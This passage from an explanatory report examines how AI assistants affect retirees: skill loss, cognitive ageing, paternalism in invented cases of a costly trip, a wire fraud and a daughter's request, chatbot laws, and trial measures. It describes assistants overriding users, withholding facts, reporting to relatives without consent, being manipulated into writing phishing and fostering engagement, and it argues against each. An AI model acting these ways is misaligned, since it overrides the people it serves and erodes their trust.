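| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (unclear) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

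The large gap in the first experiment is partly misleading. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach 3 by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 who had it, so more of the weakest people stayed in the AI group. The researchers fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 6 points, or 0.20 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

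In that experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. Later, working alone, they solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked without AI. Getting answers may have hurt their performance in a way that hints did not, but participants chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted answers may have been less interested in fractions to begin with.

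Annoyance may also explain some of the result, since participants had just lost an excellent helper in a task that paid the same however well they did. In the later experiments, people without AI also lost a sidebar, but it contained only general tips or worked solutions they had already seen. People may give up in that situation without having lost a skill. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether the effect lasted even an hour.

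Maier and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 704 people in Britain and found less harm. People who had practised fractions with an AI later solved 62% of the test problems alone, compared with 65% for those who had practised without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave a complete answer only on request. Among participants who had the assistant with no added feedback or rewards, fewer than 40% ever asked for a complete answer. Participants also knew they would be tested without the assistant.

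The researchers then tried telling some people, after each problem, how much of the work they had left to the AI and what that meant for their practice. These people asked for fewer complete answers and solved about two thirds of the test problems, compared with 60% for AI users who got no feedback. The improvement was barely statistically significant, and it brought people back to roughly the level of those who had never had AI. A points system that rewarded people for using less help did not improve their scores.

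Results from other experiments are just as mixed. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people playing a board game held an average of 27 of the 64 discs with AI help and 22 without it, but those who had help showed no reliable advantage when they later played alone. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no harm after researchers removed the AI, and modest gains among less educated participants. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar tool. Those with AI help scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they let the AI write the code.

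A finding about cover letters is directly relevant to Tom's search for work. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), people who practised with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples put in less effort, yet later wrote better letters on their own. They even did better than people who had received personal feedback from human editors. People can evidently learn from seeing good work they did not produce.

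These experiments are weak evidence about retirees. Liu and colleagues do not report their participants' ages. Maier and colleagues' participants were 18 to 80 and averaged 39, and if their ages followed a bell curve, only about 15 were 65 or over. *Cognitive Task Substitution, Cognitive Offloading, and Behavioral Dependency on Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Technologies*, a review of the research, covers mostly studies of students and professionals and only a few that included older adults.

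Most of the experiments also test whether people learn something new or keep trying for a few minutes, but many retirees would worry more about losing a skill they have had for decades. The closest evidence of such a loss, which Maier and colleagues cite, is a study of experienced doctors who examine the bowel for growths. After months of working with AI, they found fewer growths when they worked without it. The study did not assign doctors at random, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the recent experiments do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

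### Technology and slower cognitive decline

Older adults who use digital technology fare better cognitively than those who don't, the opposite of what one might expect if handing work to machines damaged their minds. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults with an average age of 69. Users had 0.42 times the odds of cognitive impairment that non-users had, so if 20% of non-users were impaired, about 10% of users would be. In studies that followed people over time, users were also about a quarter less likely to decline at any given point. Both results held after adjustment for differences in health, education and income.

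A review by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function*, similarly found that older internet users did better on mental tests. The link was about equally strong for social use, entertainment and practical tasks such as banking. But its strength varied enormously between studies, and 20 of the 31 studies measured everything at a single point in time.

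Technology may have little to do with why non-users decline more. Suppose a man of 72 finds online banking confusing and gives it up, and four years later a doctor diagnoses dementia. A study would count him as a non-user who declined, although he stopped using the bank's website because of early decline. Adjusting for education and income doesn't remove this problem. Following people for longer helps, but dementia can develop over many years.

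The studies also combine many kinds of technology and mostly cover the years before chatbots. Someone who taught herself email at 65 had to learn a difficult skill and keep relearning it as the software changed. An assistant that understands plain speech removes much of that effort, so its users may not get the same benefit, if there is one. The record of earlier tools is reassuring, though. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills, and concludes that the effect of generative AI is still an open question.

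Overall, the evidence gives older people no good reason to avoid AI assistants in order to protect their minds, or to start using them as a treatment.

### Deciding what to hand over

Paul Baltes and Margret Baltes's model of successful ageing can help people decide. They argued that people age well by combining selection, optimisation and compensation. Selection means concentrating on fewer aims, optimisation means putting time and practice into them, and compensation means finding other ways to reach them when the old ways no longer work. Their best-known example is the pianist Arthur Rubinstein, who in old age played fewer pieces, practised them more, and slowed down before fast passages so that they would sound faster.

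In these terms, an assistant is most useful for compensation and for taking over tasks that compete with a person's chosen aims. People should be more careful about handing over anything they are trying to get better at. If Anna is learning Italian for pleasure, an assistant that translates everything she wants to say will defeat the purpose, but it could sensibly sort her receipts while she studies. If she only needs to read an Italian medicine label, it makes sense to let the assistant translate.

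Which tasks to hand to an assistant depends on the person. Ruth might happily let it plan her meals, while a retired cook might consider meal planning the best part of the day. If Tom enjoys arguing about baseball statistics but hates working out a budget, the assistant could do the budget. He should still know roughly how much money comes in and goes out each month, because he will need that to spot a mistake or fraud.

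Like the resource model of retirement adjustment, this model can explain almost any outcome afterwards but doesn't predict who will do well. It also gives little guidance on who should do the selecting. The retiree has to do it, so letting an assistant plan the whole week is riskier than letting it fill in a tax form. Tom loses nothing by having it work out the bus times to his brother's house, as long as he decides that he wants to see his brother.

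### Help that fades

When someone wants to learn or keep a skill, the assistant should help less as they improve. Liu and colleagues compare this to a good mentor, who adjusts how much help to give and sometimes holds back. Suppose Tom wants to write his own letters to employers. The assistant could begin by showing him a strong letter for a similar job and explaining why it works. Next time, he could write the draft and the assistant could suggest two or three changes. By the fourth or fifth letter, it might check only for errors.

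Some evidence supports parts of this approach. Maier and colleagues describe a school experiment in which an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers prevented the drop in performance seen with an unrestricted chatbot. But they also cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more reliant on the system. So the assistant should still give Tom a complete letter if he asks for one. If applications close at midnight, it should write the letter now and leave the teaching for later.

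Tom also has to want to learn. Gradually withdrawing help is a poor idea for tasks he would be glad never to do again, which may include most paperwork. The assistant can ask once, "Do you want to get the hang of this, or just get it done?", and remember the answer. A firm that measures success by how often people use its assistant has little reason to include that question.

Abilities can also decline with age, and an assistant then has to help more. If Ruth's eyesight worsens, an assistant that once only reminded her of a letter's deadline may need to read the letter aloud, and later help her fill in the reply. It should add help only for what she can no longer manage and leave her the rest, including deciding what to write, which she can do without reading small print.

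## Help without paternalism

If an assistant leaves decisions to retirees, some of those decisions will be bad. It should make sure people know the relevant facts, say so when it has reason to disagree, and then help. It has reason to do more if someone is deceiving the person, if the person can't understand the decision, or if a life is in danger, but not because of the person's age alone.

### What counts as paternalism

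The philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets out three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. Someone acts paternalistically towards another person if they:

- interfere with that person's liberty or autonomy
- do so without the person's consent
- do so only because they believe it will make the person better off, or serve the person's interests or values

Suppose Ruth asks an assistant for flights to Lisbon, and it leaves out the direct ones because it thinks she should save her money. That meets all three conditions for paternalism. If it shows her every flight and adds that fares fall in October, it hasn't interfered. If Ruth had asked it last month to talk her out of expensive purchases, it would have her consent to try.

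Dworkin finds the first condition the hardest to define, but he counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to, as clear cases of interference. An assistant can rarely force anyone to do anything, so these are the forms of paternalism it is most likely to commit. Telling Tom that his savings will "probably be fine", just to spare him worry, would be an example.

Soft and hard paternalism differ over choices that are informed and voluntary. Dworkin uses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge who shares no language with the people nearby. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him go, whereas a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) defines the soft view a little differently, as allowing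 interference only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. On that definition, a soft paternalist could keep holding back a man who still believes the bridge is sound.

An assistant does share a language with its user, so it can usually just say that the bridge is damaged.

Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. If Ruth wants her savings to last until she is 90 but plans withdrawals that would use them up by 80, her plan defeats her aim. A weak paternalist, in Dworkin's terms, would interfere with that plan, but not with a decision to spend the money now because she would rather see Lisbon than leave money behind when she dies. A strong paternalist might interfere with both.

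An assistant can disagree with Ruth without being paternalistic. If it says "I think this is too expensive, and here is why," she is as free to decide as she was before. Keeping quiet about a serious problem to avoid upsetting an older woman is closer to paternalism, because it withholds something she would want to know. The assistant can't avoid all influence over her, since any list of options has to start with one of them, but it can tell her why that one comes first.

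### Condescension and elderspeak

Condescension means treating people as less able than they are, and an assistant can do this without interfering with their choices. For example, it could book exactly the flight Ruth asked for and still call her "dear."

Elderspeak is researchers' term for the simplified speech that people often use with older adults. It is slow and sing-song, with short sentences, pet names and a false "we", as in "Are we ready for our tablets?" Some of it is a sincere attempt to be clear. In 1999 the psychologists Susan Kemper and Tamara Harden tested its parts separately and found that expanding on important points and avoiding nested clauses helped older listeners, while very short sentences and an exaggerated pitch did not. So an assistant can explain a pension rule clearly without talking down to the person.

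Elderspeak may also make people less cooperative. Kristine Williams and colleagues filmed 20 nursing-home residents with dementia in 2009 and estimated that residents resisted care 55% of the time when staff used elderspeak, compared with 26% when staff spoke normally. Some of that difference may be because staff used more elderspeak to soothe people who were already upset.

In written chat, the equivalents are probably praise for ordinary competence, reassurance nobody asked for and explanations of things the person has just shown they understand. An evaluator can test for them by sending an assistant the same message several times from a user of 38 and several times from a user of 68. Readers who don't know which user got each reply could then rate the replies for respect. Whether age changes the content of the advice needs a separate test, because an assistant could give both users the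 same correct answer and patronise only one.

Even tactful help can be unpleasant if nobody asked for it. Smith and Goodnow (1999), in *Unasked-for support and unsolicited advice*, asked 122 people about 35 situations in which someone offers unrequested support, in areas such as health, money and memory. The participants were in three age groups, with average ages of 25, 45 and 79. All three groups found the support more unpleasant than pleasant, mainly because it implied that they were incompetent. The oldest group disliked it as much as the others did but reported receiving less of it, which surprised the researchers. They may have reported less partly because they had learned to brush it off.

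Smith and Goodnow studied help from people. A suggestion from software may feel less like a judgment of one's competence, or it may be more irritating because it comes more often. Either way, younger people dislike unrequested help too, and an assistant that pesters 30-year-olds has the same fault as one that pesters retirees.

Some people mind being helped more than others. Nagurney, Reich and Newsom (2004), in *Gender Moderates the Effects of Independence and Dependence Desires*, studied 118 married people aged 60 and over who needed help with at least one everyday activity. Men who strongly wanted to be independent were more depressed and had lower self-esteem if they received a lot of support than if they received little. Women, and men who cared less about independence, showed no such difference. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so perhaps men who strongly want independence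 accept help only when they are already doing badly. Tom, with his bad back and his silence about the layoff, might be one of these men, and an assistant should let him ask for help when he is ready, where it can.

A simple off switch would meet some of these objections. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) reviews research in which many older people preferred systems that respond only when asked. Some liked features such as exercise reminders but insisted on being able to turn them off.

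### Choice and responsibility in a nursing home

The best-known evidence that making decisions is good for older people is a nursing-home experiment by Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin. They gave 47 residents more responsibility, including a plant to care for and a choice of which night to see a film, and compared them with 44 other residents. After three weeks, 93% of the first group were rated as improved overall, while 71% of the comparison group were rated as more debilitated.

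Eighteen months after the experiment, 7 of the 47 had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 (30%). Rodin and Langer first reported the difference as highly significant. They later published a correction because they had miscalculated the statistic, and the result was only marginally significant. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

The experiment also has a flaw that a correction can't fix. The researchers assigned whole floors, not individuals, so everyone in the responsibility group lived on one floor and everyone in the comparison group on another. Better nurses on one floor, or a bout of flu on the other, could have produced the same results. The residents were also much frailer than Anna, Tom or Ruth, who already decide when to see a film. The study makes it plausible that small choices matter to people who have few of them left, but it gives no reason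 to think that an assistant would shorten Ruth's life by overruling her. The better reason not to overrule her is that the decision is hers.

### How much protection retirees need

Fraud is the strongest reason to give retirees more protection than they ask for. For *Technological Change in the Retirement Transition and the Implications for Cybersecurity Vulnerability* (2020), Morrison, Coventry and Briggs interviewed 12 people in north-east England who had retired within the previous five years. The paper describes six kinds of loss that could make retirees more vulnerable to online crime: social contact, money, routine, a feeling of competence, purpose, and help with technology.

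The loss of company is the clearest example. Within two and a half years, one former shop assistant went from talking with her old workmates every month to almost never talking with them. Retirees often replace this contact by joining social networks, where they may meet romance scammers as well as friends. They have also lost the colleagues who would have told them that an email looked odd.

These interviews can't show that retiring makes anyone more likely to be defrauded, because Morrison and colleagues did not count frauds or compare retirees with workers, and they chose topics that seemed likely to affect security. Their list is more useful as a guide to what a swindler might exploit, and Tom has lost nearly everything on it.

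Fraud is one reason to give retirees more protection, and the difficulty of recovering from a loss is another. A worker of 40 who loses $20,000 can hope to earn it back, but most retirees can't. People whose memory is failing may not notice a loss, so they may never ask an assistant for protection. Criminals also have better tools. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, Senator Mark Kelly cites an investigation in which major chatbots could be manipulated into writing phishing emails aimed at older people. For somebody who lives alone, an assistant may be the last check before money is sent.

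Age is a poor guide to who needs protecting. Morrison and colleagues make this point, though they also describe older people as being at particular risk. Both can be true, because an average difference between age groups is weak evidence about any one person. In complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission, people in their twenties have been more likely than people in their seventies to report losing money, although older victims tend to lose more. Those figures cover only people who complain.

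False alarms are the other main objection. Suppose retirees ask an assistant for help with 1,000 payments, of which 10 are fraudulent. The assistant flags 9 of the fraudulent payments and 5% of the honest ones, so about 50 of its 59 warnings are wrong. If it asks the retiree a question after each warning, about 50 people waste a minute. If it contacts a relative instead, about 50 families hear about payments that were none of their business, and some of those retirees will stop telling the assistant anything, which leaves it unable to protect them from the next fraud.

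An assistant can more easily help without being paternalistic if it responds to the situation rather than the person's age. An urgent, secret, irreversible payment to a stranger is suspicious at any age. The warning "Wire transfers are very hard to get back" is also much less insulting than "Seniors are often targeted by scammers".

### Ruth wants to spend a third of her savings

Suppose Ruth has $60,000 saved and wants to spend $20,000 of it on three months in Portugal. The argument for holding her back has three premises: she will need the money later, she hasn't considered that, and being short of money at 85 would be worse for her than missing the trip.

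The first premise is partly arithmetic. Spread over 20 years, ignoring interest, $20,000 comes to about $83 a month. Ruth may never miss that money if her pension covers her bills, but she will if she tops up her pension from savings every month. The assistant can check the second premise by asking her. The third is a judgement about what makes her life go well, which no calculation can settle. Mill, whom Dworkin quotes, thought a person's way of arranging their life was best "because it is his own mode".

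A defender of intervention could argue that the trip may leave Ruth cold and short of money at 85, and that her older self has no say in the decision. This is a serious point, but concern for her older self also supports going. At 85, with $60,000 and bad knees, Ruth might wish she had gone while she could walk up the hills of Lisbon.

If Ruth has mentioned her finances and only wants help with trains, the assistant can stay silent about the money. If she hasn't, a single warning is worthwhile, because she may not know that taking the money out of a retirement account in one year can bring a tax bill. The assistant could give her the monthly figure, mention the tax and ask whether she has kept something back for emergencies. Then it should help her find a good flat. Stalling over the booking would be hard paternalism, and telling her family would also breach her trust. The assistant could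 suggest refundable tickets so that she can change her mind.

Her age matters because she has fewer years than a 40-year-old to replace the money, but it doesn't make her worse at deciding. English law on mental capacity has a useful rule that an unwise decision is not by itself a sign that someone is unable to decide.

### Tom is about to wire money

A recruiter offers Tom a job answering customers' emails from home. The recruiter says Tom must first wire $2,500 today for a computer, and that the company will refund the money with his first pay. Tom asks the assistant to help him fill in the transfer form.

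The case for stepping in goes as follows:

1. The recruiter may well be a swindler, since honest employers rarely ask new staff to send them money.
2. If so, Tom isn't choosing what he thinks he is choosing. He has agreed to pay for a job, and there is no job.
3. He probably couldn't get the money back.
4. Checking would take an hour or a day, and an honest employer would wait.

The argument depends most on its second premise, which puts Tom in the position of the man on the bridge, so even a soft paternalist could hold him back while he finds out. The fourth premise is the weakest, because Tom has been out of work for a while and may feel that with any delay he could lose the only offer he has had.

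| What the assistant does | If the recruiter is honest | If the recruiter is a swindler |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Tom gets the job | Tom loses $2,500 |
| Warns him once | Tom loses a minute and may be annoyed | Tom may stop, unless the swindler has told him to expect warnings |
| Holds off and helps him check | Tom pays a little later | Tom probably finds out in time |
| Tells his brother without asking | Tom loses some privacy and some trust in the assistant | His brother may stop him, or Tom may hide the next payment |

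Holding off is the best choice here. The assistant should say that this looks like a common fraud and explain why. It can then find the company's number from a source independent of the recruiter and suggest that Tom call it before he fills in anything. It could also suggest that he talk to his brother or the bank. Bank staff may ask questions too. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged care providers, reports a proposal from a Senate hearing that banks should intervene when people withdraw or transfer large amounts.

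If Tom rings and the job is real, the assistant should help him pay. But he might refuse to ring and insist that he knows what he is doing. Saying so doesn't make him informed, and arguing may not settle it. The assistant can still decline to prepare the transfer because it shouldn't help a probable thief. That reason isn't paternalistic, and Tom remains free to go to the bank himself. If he has already sent the money, the assistant should get him to ring the bank's fraud line at once, without lecturing him, because banks can sometimes recall a payment.

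An assistant that can make payments has more power, and should get Tom's agreement to any safeguards before an emergency. When he sets it up, it could ask whether he wants a one-day wait on any payment over $500 to someone he hasn't paid before. If he says yes, he has consented to the wait, so it isn't paternalistic by Dworkin's definition. Turning the rule off should also take a day, because otherwise a swindler would tell him to turn it off.

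### A daughter asks about her father's memory

Walter, another invented retiree, is 79. In one week he has asked an assistant four times whether he has paid his electricity bill, and he has paid it twice. His daughter Claire, who set up the account, writes to ask whether he is "slipping" and wants the assistant to tell her if he does. The argument for telling her is this:

1. Walter's questions show that his memory is failing.
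2. If his memory is failing, he can't decide who should know about it.
3. Claire will use the information to help him.

All three premises are doubtful. People ask an assistant the same thing repeatedly because asking is easier than remembering. Grief, poor sleep, depression and some medicines can also make people forgetful, and an assistant can't tell these from dementia. English law ties capacity to a particular decision at a particular time, whereas the second premise treats it as all or nothing. To have capacity, a person has to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. Walter might be unable to manage an investment account but still able to say that he doesn't want his daughter reading his messages. Most daughters who write a message like Claire's are worried and mean well, but relatives sometimes steal from older people,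 and the assistant has only Claire's word for who she is.

The assistant should still speak up, because Walter may be losing money and may have a condition that a doctor could treat. A single warning isn't enough, since he may forget it. The assistant should tell him what has happened, without a diagnosis: "The electricity company has had two payments from you this month. Shall I help you get one back?" It could offer to keep a list of paid bills and to check with him before he pays one again, a delay he is likely to welcome. If the pattern continues, it should suggest that he see his doctor and ask whether he would like Claire to come.

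The assistant shouldn't report on Walter to Claire unless he agrees, or hint at the answer by sounding worried. It can tell her that it doesn't share his conversations without his permission, and help her work out how to raise the subject with him, what a doctor would want to know, and how he could give her authority over his finances while he is still able to. But if Walter is in immediate danger, for example if he writes that he is lost in the snow, the assistant should get emergency help, calling for it directly if it can.

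Anna could settle all of this now, at 65. An assistant could ask whom she would want it to contact, about what and when, and ask again every year or so. She might choose her husband, for emergencies only. The research that An reviews suggests that these details matter to people, who wanted a say in what a system passes on about them and how it portrays them. One participant wanted the system to describe her as a happy person. Advance consent won't help people who never get round to giving it, so respecting privacy will leave some people like Walter without help for longer than they should be. Asking early reduces this harm.

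### What the rules require

China has made the most direct attempt to protect older users by law, and it changed its approach between the draft and the final text. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published the draft on 27 December 2025. Five government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

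| | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency contact at registration | Required for minors and older users | Providers must ask every user for details such as age and a guardian or emergency contact |
| When the provider must alert that contact | An older user's life, health or property is in danger, or any user clearly raises suicide or self-harm | Any user is suffering or has suffered a major loss of property, or clearly shows that their life is at risk |
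| A person takes over the conversation | Required if a user clearly raises suicide or self-harm | Not required |
| Imitating an older user's relatives | Banned | No longer banned, though minors may not have virtual relatives or partners |
| Other duties to older users | Offering psychological support or emergency help when they are in danger | Guidance on healthy use, prominent risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help |

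The final measures therefore rely less on age, but they extend the most intrusive protection to everybody. The full text, in a translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), doesn't require the user's permission for an alert about lost property. If Tom had named his brother when he signed up for a companion chatbot in Shanghai, and later told it about the $2,500, the provider would have to contact his brother if it judged the loss to be major. Naming him could count as advance consent, but that consent is weak if nobody can register without giving a name. The measures also exclude question-and-answer services and work assistants that offer no continuing emotional interaction, so they wouldn't require an alert if Tom told one of those about the money.

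Chinese and foreign experts have criticised both versions. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), warned that the draft's requirement to bring a stranger into what a user thought was a private conversation could make a crisis worse. The final text drops that requirement. Dong and Wang (2026) object that the final measures use a single standard to decide who is vulnerable, and propose adding a person's mental condition. Mental condition would be a better guide than age, but providers would have to assess their users' mental health to apply it. The policy researcher Xin Yanyan writes in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that regulators will have to keep working on how to balance users' autonomy with their protection.

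American states' chatbot laws have concentrated on children. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states with such laws as of June 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists their common features: reminders that the user is talking to an AI, a procedure for users who mention suicide, and extra safeguards for minors. It lists no extra safeguards for older people. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder at least every three hours for every user, while California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require timed reminders only for minors.

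Retirees do benefit from the parts of chatbot laws that cover everyone. For instance, the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires companion chatbots to try to detect suicidal thoughts in any user and refer that person to a crisis service. The state's newest law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, applies only to users under 18. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that it bans a dozen "unsafe" features for them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the companion chatbot laws in Oregon and Washington described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. California's has applied since January 2026.

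The U.S. Senate's *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* (2026) is still a bill. Senators Kelly and Jim Justice introduced it on 23 July, and it then went to the commerce committee. Although it is named for seniors and defines an older adult as someone aged 65 or over, its main duties would protect users of every age, and companies wouldn't have to find out users' ages. The advocacy group EPIC (2026) deliberately took the same approach in its own model bill.

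Several provisions of the Senate bill fit the three cases well. Companies would have to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from exploiting memory problems or isolation, discouraging people from asking family for help, or pressing them to stay when they try to leave. In a crisis, a chatbot would have to refer the user to emergency services, a professional or a crisis line, but not to a relative.

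Its rule on "high-stakes decisions" would suit Tom better than Ruth. These decisions include withdrawing or transferring money, so a chatbot that gave either of them tailored guidance would have to tell them to check with a trusted person, a caregiver or a licensed professional before acting. Tom should certainly talk to somebody before he wires $2,500. Ruth could fairly object to being told to consult a caregiver about paying for her holiday. But the rule lets the chatbot choose whom to suggest, so it could suggest that she ask a tax adviser about the withdrawal, as it would with a 40-year-old customer.

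## How to tell whether an assistant has helped

The best way to tell whether an assistant has helped is to measure what each person wanted to change, and compare them over at least a year with similar people who had other kinds of help. Such a trial would need hundreds of people per group, because most retirees are doing well and have little to gain. How often people use an assistant is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to whether they benefit. Tests of conversations are much quicker than a trial and can weed out bad assistants, but they can't show that a good one improves anyone's life.

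### Why more use can mean less help

Suppose one assistant helps Tom fill in a benefits form in a single ten-minute conversation, while another keeps misunderstanding him, so he needs four conversations of 15 minutes each. A company that measured success by minutes of use would score the worse assistant six times as high.

*Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than eight years of the team's research with over 100 participants. In their early studies, the researchers put smart speakers in the homes of older people with mild cognitive impairment (more trouble with memory or thinking than is usual for their age) and of the relatives or partners who help them. They judged success mainly by how often people spoke to the device, but some of the heaviest users were unhappy because they were repeating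 requests that had failed.

One of these studies tested medication reminders with seven pairs of people for 20 weeks. About 38% of interactions came from misunderstandings. People rephrased their answers, or asked why the speaker was reminding them about a pill they thought they had taken. If clearer reminders had prevented all of these interactions, a company tracking engagement would have seen use fall by more than a third.

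People can also benefit from an assistant without doing anything that companies usually count as using it. Zubatiy and colleagues are now testing Robin, an assistant built on a large language model, in an assisted living community. It speaks to residents twice a day, at times they choose, about things like the weather and the day's activities. One resident asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it just work?" Someone might hear that the art class starts at two and go to it without ever saying a word to Robin. The record would look the same if they had been in the shower and missed the message.

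Return visits are just as ambiguous, since people come back both to things they like and to problems they haven't solved. Satisfaction is more informative, because few people will stick with an assistant they dislike. But *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers, whether or not they are correct. Retirees may also be satisfied with bad pension advice when they get it, because its cost may not appear for 15 years.

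Companies still have a reason to count use, since subscriptions and advertising bring in more money when people keep coming back. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of social media feeds, which companies tune for engagement and which keep people scrolling longer than they meant to. Use is a bad target, though, because it falls when an assistant succeeds in getting someone out of the house. If Anna joins a choir and chats less on Tuesdays, the company would record a loss. A company could fairly reply that nobody benefits from an assistant they never open, and that customers who renew must see some value in it. Records of use also help to find people who gave up in the first week.

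### Interviews or counts

Zubatiy and colleagues mainly recommend giving more weight to what people say than to what researchers can count. Their participants talked about relief, companionship, trust and independence, and never about numbers of interactions. Interviews also showed that the reminders failed because the speaker had no information about people's pillboxes or changes to their medicines. A retired English teacher said Robin discussed her book like "a student who used SparkNotes", an opinion no log would have captured.

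Interviews can't replace measurement, however. They can't show how someone would have fared without the assistant, and polite answers and dropouts can distort them as easily as they distort surveys. The 38% figure is itself a count, which the researchers got by going through the logs and working out what had gone wrong. Earlier, they had mistakenly treated every interaction as a success.

It makes sense to use interviews to learn what matters to people and why something failed, and to compare groups to see whether anything changed. Researchers should interview people in every group of a trial, including those who dropped out. Otherwise they may credit the assistant with a change that happened to everyone.

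### Matching the measure to the aim

Anna, Tom and Ruth want different things, so no single score will tell us whether an assistant has helped all three of them.

| Aim | Measure | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| A satisfying retirement | One question about how satisfying it has been | Very, moderately or not at all |
| Quality of life | CASP-19 questionnaire | 0 to 57 |
| Purpose | Life Engagement Test | 6 to 30 |
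| Company | Diary of time spent with other people | Hours in a week |
| Keeping a skill | Tasks done without the assistant | Share done correctly |
| Sound money decisions | Comparison with a goal written down beforehand | Rating by an independent adviser |

**Retirement satisfaction.** The Health and Retirement Study uses the question in the table, which is quick and clear but misses small changes because it allows only three answers. Ruth would probably say "very" from the start, so her score couldn't rise. Tom might not answer, because he doesn't think of himself as retired.

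CASP-19 is a quality-of-life questionnaire that covers control, autonomy, self-realisation and pleasure. *Psychometric properties and confirmatory factor analysis of the CASP-19* reports that researchers developed it with 263 people aged 65 to 75. People say how often each of 19 statements applies to them, from "never" (0) to "often" (3). Four statements are about control and five about each of the other areas. Autonomy here means freedom from other people's interference, which makes the scale unusually suitable for detecting an assistant that nags. *Quality of life in older adults with mood states* reports a correlation of 0.63 between CASP-19 and an older measure of life satisfaction, so the two overlap only partly.

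The total can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose Anna gains three points for pleasure from her choir but loses three for autonomy because the assistant keeps checking up on her. Her total stays the same. Researchers should therefore report scores for the four areas as well as the total, although they disagree about whether the questions divide into four areas.

A person's score can also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. *Trajectories of generalized anxiety disorder, major depression* explains that the questions on control and autonomy partly reflect the limits that health and money put on people. If Tom's back gets worse, his score may fall even in a year when the assistant was useful to him. A randomised trial deals with this problem.

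Totals from the shorter, 12-question version can also be misread. Some researchers score each answer from 0 to 3 and others from 1 to 4, as in *Associations of childhood health and financial situation with quality of life*, so identical answers produce totals 12 points apart.

**Purpose.** The Life Engagement Test has six statements about whether people value what they do, each with five possible answers. *Purpose in Life in Older Adults* (AshaRani, Lai and colleagues, 2022) reports that when people take the test twice, their scores correlate at 0.61 to 0.76. At a correlation of 0.7, about a third of people's scores would rise or fall by more than three quarters of a standard deviation without any help. The test, like the short loneliness scale, is therefore better suited to measuring groups than individuals.

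The test also doesn't measure whether a person is needed. AshaRani and colleagues found that none of the six purpose questionnaires in their review covered mattering to others. If Tom starts keeping score for the baseball team, the most important change in his life, that other people now rely on him, might barely affect his result. Researchers could add a question such as "Who would notice if you didn't turn up this week?", though they would have to test it first.

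**Time with other people.** Each evening for a week, people can write down whom they spoke to, other than the assistant, and for how long. The hours can mislead because an hour with a physiotherapist counts as much as an hour with a friend, and because some people, like Ruth, don't want more company. The diary should therefore be used with a question about whether people see as much of others as they would like, and with the UCLA Loneliness Scale if the aim is to reduce loneliness.

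**Tasks done unaided.** A researcher could hand Anna a letter from an insurer and ask what the insurer wants, by when, and whom she would ring about it. Scoring her answers against those she gave at the start would show how her ability to manage without the assistant has changed. She needs a different letter each time, or she may improve by remembering the last one. A lower score isn't a harm if she was glad to hand over her paperwork.

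Before the trial, each person writes down what they want from their money, such as "pay the rent until I'm 67 without borrowing". Later, an adviser who doesn't know which group the person was in judges whether their money decisions served that goal.

Ibrahim and colleagues similarly argue for judging whether users reached their goals, days or weeks afterwards if necessary. But they suggest defining overreliance as relying on a model and not getting the desired outcome, which doesn't separate bad advice from bad luck. Tom could follow excellent advice about an interview and still not get the job. By the same definition, someone who put all their savings into one company's shares on a chatbot's advice and got rich would have relied on it appropriately. The adviser should therefore judge each decision on what the person could have known at the time, and separately record how it turned out.

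### A trial with recent retirees

No published trial has followed recent retirees who use an assistant for a year. A good one would recruit people who had left their main job in the past 12 months, including those who were laid off, and assign them at random to three groups:

- The **assistant** group gets an assistant that asks what they want before it offers help.
- The **human support** group gets a weekly half-hour call from a trained volunteer, who begins with the same questions.
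- The **active control** group gets the same device with word games and a general guide to retirement, and the same amount of contact with the researchers.

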